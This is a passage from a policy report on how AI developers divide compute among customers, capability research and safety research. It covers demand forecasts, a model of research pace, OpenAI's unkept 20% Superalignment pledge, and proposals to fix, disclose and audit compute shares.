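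OpenAI's plans also depend on money from customers and partners. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays projections that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and to use up $278 billion of cash. Revenue and partners' financing would have to cover at least the remaining $578 billion. Annual revenue would have to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

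Developers can raise money faster than they can get chips. Anthropic's lenders will release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive. Investors lent another $15.2 billion for this expansion's data centres before construction began, and any delay in building them would delay the compute. Installing chips in a finished building is quicker. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

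A developer that can't wait for new chips can rent existing ones, as Anthropic did in 2026. But the world's supply is nearly fixed over a few months, so one developer's extra compute comes from somebody else, and the price rises. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Renting from others will become harder as the leading developers grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's production of chips. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base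 of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The premise that compute is fixed therefore holds for some months after an unexpected rise in demand, but is mostly false over a year or two. It could hold for longer around 2030 if the leading developers have taken most of the available supply by then.

### Whether demand grows faster than supply

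The best evidence for rapid growth in demand is the number of tokens that AI companies process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that this number has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. It estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. If both rates applied to a developer whose customers used 27% of its compute, they would want 79% of it after one year and more than all of it during the second.

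Tokens are a weak measure of demand for compute, however, because a small model uses far less compute per token than a large one. Epoch AI does not know the average size of the models that produced these tokens, and Google's totals include the short summaries in its search results. If the average compute per token fell by two-thirds in a year, a tenfold rise in tokens would need only about 3.3 times the compute, and the supply of compute would keep up.

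Greater efficiency might also create more demand. When many people predicted that DeepSeek's cheap models would lower spending on chips, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would probably raise total spending on compute. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, similarly says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better models make better products possible, which generate more demand. Her statement is weak evidence because OpenAI was trying to justify a very large compute budget, but revenue growth at both companies is consistent with it.

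Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold growth is also for demand at current prices. If customers want more than developers can supply, developers can charge more. Epoch AI expects people who need the best models to pay higher prices, while everyday users move to smaller models. It expects the shortage to be worst for agents that work with long documents or large codebases, because the chips it studied can produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. Automated researchers would probably need to handle long inputs too, so they would compete with the customers whose work is hardest to serve.

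Demand for a single developer's models can rise or fall faster than demand for AI as a whole. For example, Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when its models were weaker relative to competitors', though Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If a developer's better model takes customers from a rival, the rival may have spare chips that the developer may be able to rent, as Anthropic rented chips from SpaceX. Demand is therefore most likely to outgrow supply when it rises at all the leading developers at once.

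### Whether developers would put customers first

Automated research would make a chip more valuable both in research and in serving customers, but a rough comparison using Gan's model of this period suggests that its value in research would rise more. In the model, as AI improves from automating coding to outperforming top experts, the same compute produces ten times as much research progress. Each unit of compute also gives customers ten times the quality of service, but returns diminish, so the value of serving customers grows with the square root of quality times quantity. If total compute and its split stayed the same, one more chip would then add 10 times as much to research progress as at the start, but only about 3.2 times as much to the value customers receive. If further progress remained equally valuable, the developer should move chips towards research.

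Gan assumed the tenfold improvements and the square root rather than measuring them, and different numbers could reverse the result. If customers' benefits rose in direct proportion to quality, both uses would become ten times as valuable. The comparison also assumes that AI does useful research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the developer should run no copies of it and keep the compute for experiments. A model could therefore attract many customers before it made research compute much more valuable.

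A developer can protect compute for research by rationing customers' usage, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It can also keep its best model for its own researchers, so that customers don't use compute on that model and rivals can't use the model in their own research. But withholding the model loses the developer sales, and probably some customers if a rival releases something similar.

Developers may be able to free compute for research by raising prices, while losing little revenue. With a price elasticity of 1.1, in line with the short-run estimates that Gan cites, a developer that raised prices by 10% would sell about 10% fewer tokens and lose only about 1% of its revenue. It could then move a tenth of its customer compute to research. A developer acting alone would probably lose more, because its customers could switch to rivals, but the estimates suggest that an industry-wide shortage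 would not force developers to choose between revenue and research.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction. Amodei has said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of that pressure comes from compute contracts, which require Anthropic to pay much of the money however little its customers use. But Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It has since tried to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

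Whether these contracts would force Anthropic to take compute from research depends on how much it earns from each chip that serves customers. At its early 2026 margin, sales would cover the whole compute bill if paying customers used 15% of the compute. If competition halved prices and costs stayed the same, customers would have to use 30%. At OpenAI's 2025 margin, they would have to use 67%, and a developer in that position would have to either serve many more customers or find outside money for research. Fixed contracts can also help research, because if customer demand falls short, the developer can use the spare chips for experiments at little extra cost.

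Shareholders may prefer profits this year to research that pays off later, but they have limited power at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's amended registration statement, the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders could protect research from shareholders who disagreed, though they could not ignore lenders and suppliers. They could also decide to slow research for safety reasons, and customers might then get more compute even though their demand had not caused the slowdown.

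The premise that customers come first is the weakest of the four. Google gives DeepMind's research first priority for its compute, and the maximum share of Anthropic's compute for paying customers fell in early 2026 while demand was rising very quickly. OpenAI's new emphasis on revenue is the best evidence for the premise, but even OpenAI intends to protect work on its main reasoning models.

### Inference chips

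Customers and experiments would compete less if they used different chips. OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño with help from Broadcom. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to start using it for customers' queries later that year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the chip isn't designed for training new models, and that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

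An automated researcher is a model producing tokens, so Jalapeño should be able to run one. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes it as a chip for language models, especially interactive agents. SemiAnalysis found that it performs well across many kinds of inference and is not specialised for OpenAI's own models. The chip could also evaluate models, generate synthetic data, and produce the task attempts that take up most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Other chips would have to adjust the model's parameters after those attempts and run any experiment that trains a model from scratch.

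In OpenAI's tests on three openly published models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparison systems from Nvidia. At those ratios, customer demand that takes 100 megawatts to serve on the Nvidia systems would take about 53 to 67 megawatts on Jalapeño. If electricity limits a developer's compute, the developer could use the power saved, and the Nvidia chips that had served those customers, for experiments.

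But specialised chips protect customers better than they protect experiments. A developer can move Nvidia chips from training to serving customers if demand surges, but if research becomes more valuable, it can use Jalapeño chips only for inference, such as running AI researchers. A developer that expects to automate research therefore has reason not to buy too many inference chips, even if they are the cheapest way to serve customers. OpenAI says it will keep using chips from Nvidia and others for both training and serving customers.

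Developers also choose between customers and research each time they order chips. Inference chips and training chips both need money, electricity and factory capacity, so a developer that orders more of one can usually get less of the other. Specialised chips therefore reduce crowding out only after they arrive.

### How much research would slow

Gan's model expresses the pace of research as

pace = φ × (research share × total compute)^ε

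Here φ measures how productive the current AI model is at research, and ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Halving research compute halves the pace if ε is 1, and cuts it by 29% (to 1/√2 of its previous value) if ε is 0.5.

Suppose that the 73% of its compute that Anthropic did not use for paying customers in early 2026 all went to research, and that research's share then fell to 50%. With ε = 0.5, the pace of research would be (50/73)^0.5, or about 83%, of what it would have been had the share stayed at 73%. This ratio is the same whether or not total compute is growing, because growth raises both paces by the same factor.

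The growth rate of total compute determines how quickly research regains its earlier amount of compute. If total compute doubles every six months, research that loses half its share is back to its earlier number of chips in six months. The drop from 73% to 50% takes only 3.3 months to make up. If compute doubles once a year, these times double to 12 and 6.6 months. Even after regaining its earlier amount of compute, research remains slower than it would have been with its old share.

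The total delay is easier to interpret than the fall in pace. Gan considers the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts, which would take 18 months if research's share of compute were not cut. This is based on a scenario from the group behind AI 2027. Halving research's share throughout delays the end of the period by 4.1 months with ε = 0.5 and compute doubling every six months. With no growth in compute, the delay is 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because a slower developer reaches each later stage when compute is more plentiful.

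The same formula gives the delays for a fall from 73% to 50%:

| ε | Fall in pace | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 1.6 months | 1.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.2 months | 2.8 months | 3.7 months |
| 0.8 | 26% | 2.7 months | 3.9 months | 6.4 months |
| 1 | 32% | 2.9 months | 4.5 months | 8.3 months |

A delay of two months would matter a great deal to a developer racing a close rival, but much less to someone forecasting when research will be automated. The delay exceeds half a year only if the pace of research depends strongly on compute and total compute barely grows.

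Gan assumed 0.5, but the true value is uncertain because estimates of how well research labour can replace experiments contradict each other. Doubling every six months is also a fast case. It matches the growth in Anthropic's compute spending in the year to mid-2026, but Anthropic was growing unusually quickly, and growth in spending is not the same as growth in the number of chips.

The rule also treats all research compute as one quantity, but a developer might cut only experiments. Suppose 20 of the original 73 percentage points go to final training runs, synthetic data and running the automated researchers. If the developer protects those 20, experiments fall from 53 points to 30, a cut of 43%. With ε = 0.5 for research compute as a whole, the pace then falls by about 19% if the elasticity of substitution between experiments and the other uses is 1. If nothing can replace experiments,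 the pace falls by 25% and part of the protected compute is wasted.

### Conditions for crowding out

Research would lose compute only if customers took more than the entire increase in total compute. The table shows how fast customers' compute would have to grow in one year for this to happen.

| Growth in total compute | Customers start with 27% | Customers start with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.7 times | 3 times |
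| 3.4 times | 9.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 4 times | 12.1 times | 7 times |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate for growth in the world's inference capacity. If customers' compute grew tenfold, as the number of tokens has, a developer that started with 73% of its compute in research would have about as much research compute after a year as before. Its pace would still be about 47% lower than if research had kept its share, assuming ε = 0.5. A developer that already gave half its compute to customers would reach this point much sooner. Inference Magazine's very rough guess is that customers get 60% of compute and experiments get 10%. With that split, raising the customers' share by five percentage points would halve the experiments' share if all the extra compute came from experiments.

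Customers are most likely to crowd out experiments at a developer that already serves many of them, earns a thin margin and can no longer find extra compute to rent. Such a developer needs a lot of sales to pay for its contracts, and those sales pay for little new research. The risk is probably greatest when models can do a wide range of skilled work but still need people to direct their research, because better models then raise sales more than they raise the value of experiments. OpenAI's research agents were at roughly this stage in 2026.

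Research is more likely to crowd out customers once AI systems can direct research well, especially at a developer with high margins, plenty of cash and a close rival. With high margins, each sale pays for several times the compute it uses, and a small lead in research may be worth more than the customers the developer turns away. Customers could get the compute back later. Gan's model assumes that capability research eventually reaches an endpoint and no longer needs its chips. The customers' share of compute then rises from 45% to 95% if all those chips can serve customers, but stays at 45% if they suit only training.

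## Proposals to fix or disclose compute shares

Developers have so far divided their compute as they saw fit. OpenAI once promised a fixed share to safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, but people who knew the team's work say the company never provided it. Outside groups now propose that governments set minimum shares, or that companies at least report how they use their compute. Both proposals require someone to tell one use from another. The hardest uses to tell apart are safety research and capability research, which makes models better at tasks.

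### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to 20%. The team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reassessments. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

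The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the company's total kept growing.

Suppose this total tripled every year, the rate Epoch AI's Josh You estimates for OpenAI's spending. A team that received 20% of the 2023 amount every year would have had 20% of the company's compute in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and under 1% in the fourth. Over the four years, it would have received 2% of the company's compute, or 0.5% if the pledge meant 5% of the 2023 amount each year. The percentages would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

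Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism by promising more safety work, especially testing of models under development. According to Tech Brew, Altman later told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither statement commits OpenAI to a specific share of compute for safety.

### Minimum shares for safety and customers

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D budgets. Budgets include salaries, so a company could meet this target partly by hiring. In 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute, far below a third. The estimate covered a single week and relied on best-effort labels. If research used 73% of Anthropic's compute, safety got about 4% of the total, while a third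 of research compute would have been 24%.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the group behind AI 2027, proposes that the US government set minimum shares of developers' compute for outside customers and safety research. In its example, at least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research that the developers publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research, including running the AI systems that do it. The group wants to slow AI development from about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, while letting companies keep earning revenue. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

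Under Gan's rule for the pace of research, with ε = 0.5, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute would reduce its pace to 32% of what it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. That would raise the pace to 45%.

The customer minimum would also require a large change. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. To reach 70% with the same total, Anthropic would have to sell about 2.6 times as many tokens. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.1, prices would have to fall by about 58%, and revenue would rise by only about 9%. Customers already waiting for capacity could use some of the compute without a price cut, as could free users if the rule counted them.

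The AI Futures Project itself considers fixed shares second best to having the government limit the risk each company creates. A fixed share would cause most of its delay early, when models are less capable. The group would prefer to slow down later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. However, fixed shares are easier for auditors to check and would be harder for a government to use against a company it disliked.

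One objection is that foreign competitors would keep going. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so rules that apply only in the United States could gain about a year at most.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Any increase in safety research's share of compute must come from customers or capability research. Gan uses a model to compare these two sources for a regulator who wants to lower the risk that people lose control of AI while limiting the loss of service to customers. The model starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

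Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but does not delay new models. Taking it from capability research delays every later model, as well as the date when that research reaches its endpoint and its chips become free for customers. Slower research also gives safety researchers more time before models reach each new level of capability, but the company is exposed to the dangers of each level for longer, which offsets part of that benefit.

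Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, after compute taken from customers has raised safety's share to 14.8%. Gan measures service on the model's own index.

| Source of the extra point | Hazard removed | Service lost | Hazard removed per unit of service |
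|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all its chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers therefore causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers can eventually use all the chips that the research frees, because they then lose a great deal from delay. If those chips suit only training, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss. The two losses are equal if customers can use 63.5% of all compute after capability research ends.

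The answer also depends on how much compute capability research starts with. Losing one percentage point of compute delays the finish by 0.09 months if research starts with 65%, and by 0.11 months if it starts with 50%. Above about 64%, the delay harms customers so little that taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use every chip that research frees. Below 42%, taking it from customers does less harm, even if they could use none of those chips.

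Gan applies this result to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes that capability research should supply the extra safety compute. The conclusion is fragile because not all of the 73% is capability research. If free users and other internal uses took 6%, as they may have in 2025, and safety took 4%, capability research got 63%, just below the point where the conclusion changes. Estimates of OpenAI's research share were above that point in 2024 and below it in 2025.

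Under Gan's main limit on lost service, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. If the compute is taken from serving customers, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety, then falls to 5% by the halfway point in capability, lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. Early safety research protects against more of the later risk, and customers lose less because there is less compute to give up and the models are not yet as good.

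### What rests on assumed risk figures

These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% "for the sake of example" and guessed that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and used it to set how productive safety research is in the model. With a starting risk of 25%, the best schedule funded by customers reduces the risk to 14%.

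The comparison between customers and capability research gives the same result for every starting risk Gan tried, from 5% to 75%, but it depends on other assumptions. If ε is below 0.31, capability research is the better source of compute, however much compute customers can use. If ε is above 0.85, customers are the better source. The case for taking compute from customers is stronger when safety research is less productive, because the extra time gained by slowing capability research then produces less safety knowledge.

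Short-run estimates of demand for tokens suggest that the value of service to customers levels off faster than Gan's square-root rule implies. If so, taking compute from customers would sacrifice more value than the rule predicts, and capability research would be the better place to take it from.

### Reporting compute by use

Governments could also let developers choose the split and ask them to report it. Chan and colleagues propose this as one of 14 ways to track the automation of AI research. AI systems that replace human researchers need compute to run, so automation should increase internal inference. But a growing company would probably use more internal inference even without further automation. Comparing internal inference with customer inference helps separate the effect of automation from that of growth.

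Dean's forecast for AI 2027 shows why it could be useful to compare the compute used to run AI researchers with the compute used for customer inference. Running AI researchers takes only 1% of the developer's compute in 2024 and 6% in late 2027, but relative to customer inference, it rises from 3% to 46%.

The ratio could still mislead, because it would rise if a company lost customers and fall if its research agents needed less compute. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including the number of researchers and compute's share of R&D spending. They also warn that a company might understate how far it had automated research if it feared government intervention.

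Commercial secrecy is probably the main obstacle to disclosure. Chan and colleagues rate these figures as highly sensitive, because disclosing them would show competitors how much compute a developer has and how productive its research is. Many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry.

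IFP, a Washington think tank, wants companies to publish their own compute breakdowns. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, it argues that most leading developers already know the industry-level technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. It makes an exception for some details of breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. But it opposes requiring the breakdowns by law, so the companies with the most to hide could decline to publish them.

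Developers may also lack suitable records. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, though its one-week estimate for safety shows that it can label its research at least roughly. Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could classify jobs on a cluster and another could classify the logs of internal agents.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An outside check could start with cloud companies. Research that Gan cites found that these companies can tell whether a customer's workload is training or inference. This would help to enforce a ban on large training runs, but checking a minimum share for customers requires knowing what the computation is for. Much research is also inference, so a cloud company could easily mistake it for serving customers. A cloud company also sees only the chips it supplies, so none would see all of Anthropic's computing, which is rented from several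 companies, or the work Google does in its own data centres.

A developer could also label research compute as compute for serving customers. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside company could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data, and send the data back to the developer. The developer could also train on ordinary customers' conversations. The group proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It also proposes placing auditors inside the companies, with access similar to privileged employees', and protecting staff who report violations.

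If the rule counted chip-hours, a developer could evade it even while serving real customers. The developer could meet its minimum by serving them inefficiently, which would use more chips without giving them more service.

Separating safety research from capability research is harder still, because much work contributes to both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. The developer also knows far more than an auditor about what an experiment is for.

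The AI Futures Project would try to avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A developer that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with competitors. However, researchers might avoid using the company's newest methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the work less relevant to the newest models. The group would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it towards 25% after improving the rules.

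Gan recommends the opposite order, with the most safety compute at the start. Gan's main results assume that the regulator can observe and enforce every use of compute, and that safety research does not advance capabilities. Gan also tested rules chosen before the regulator knows how safety research works. When safety research might advance capabilities, the chosen rule could make catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points more likely than an informed choice would. Without this side effect, the difference was at most 0.15 points.

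No current agreement has tested such rules. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for internal monitoring and independent auditors but, as Gan points out, sets no compute share for safety. IFP thinks existing technology and the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules. An international agreement would need stronger checks, because each side could gain by secretly breaking it. IFP therefore recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, where governments and companies could develop such checks before they need them.
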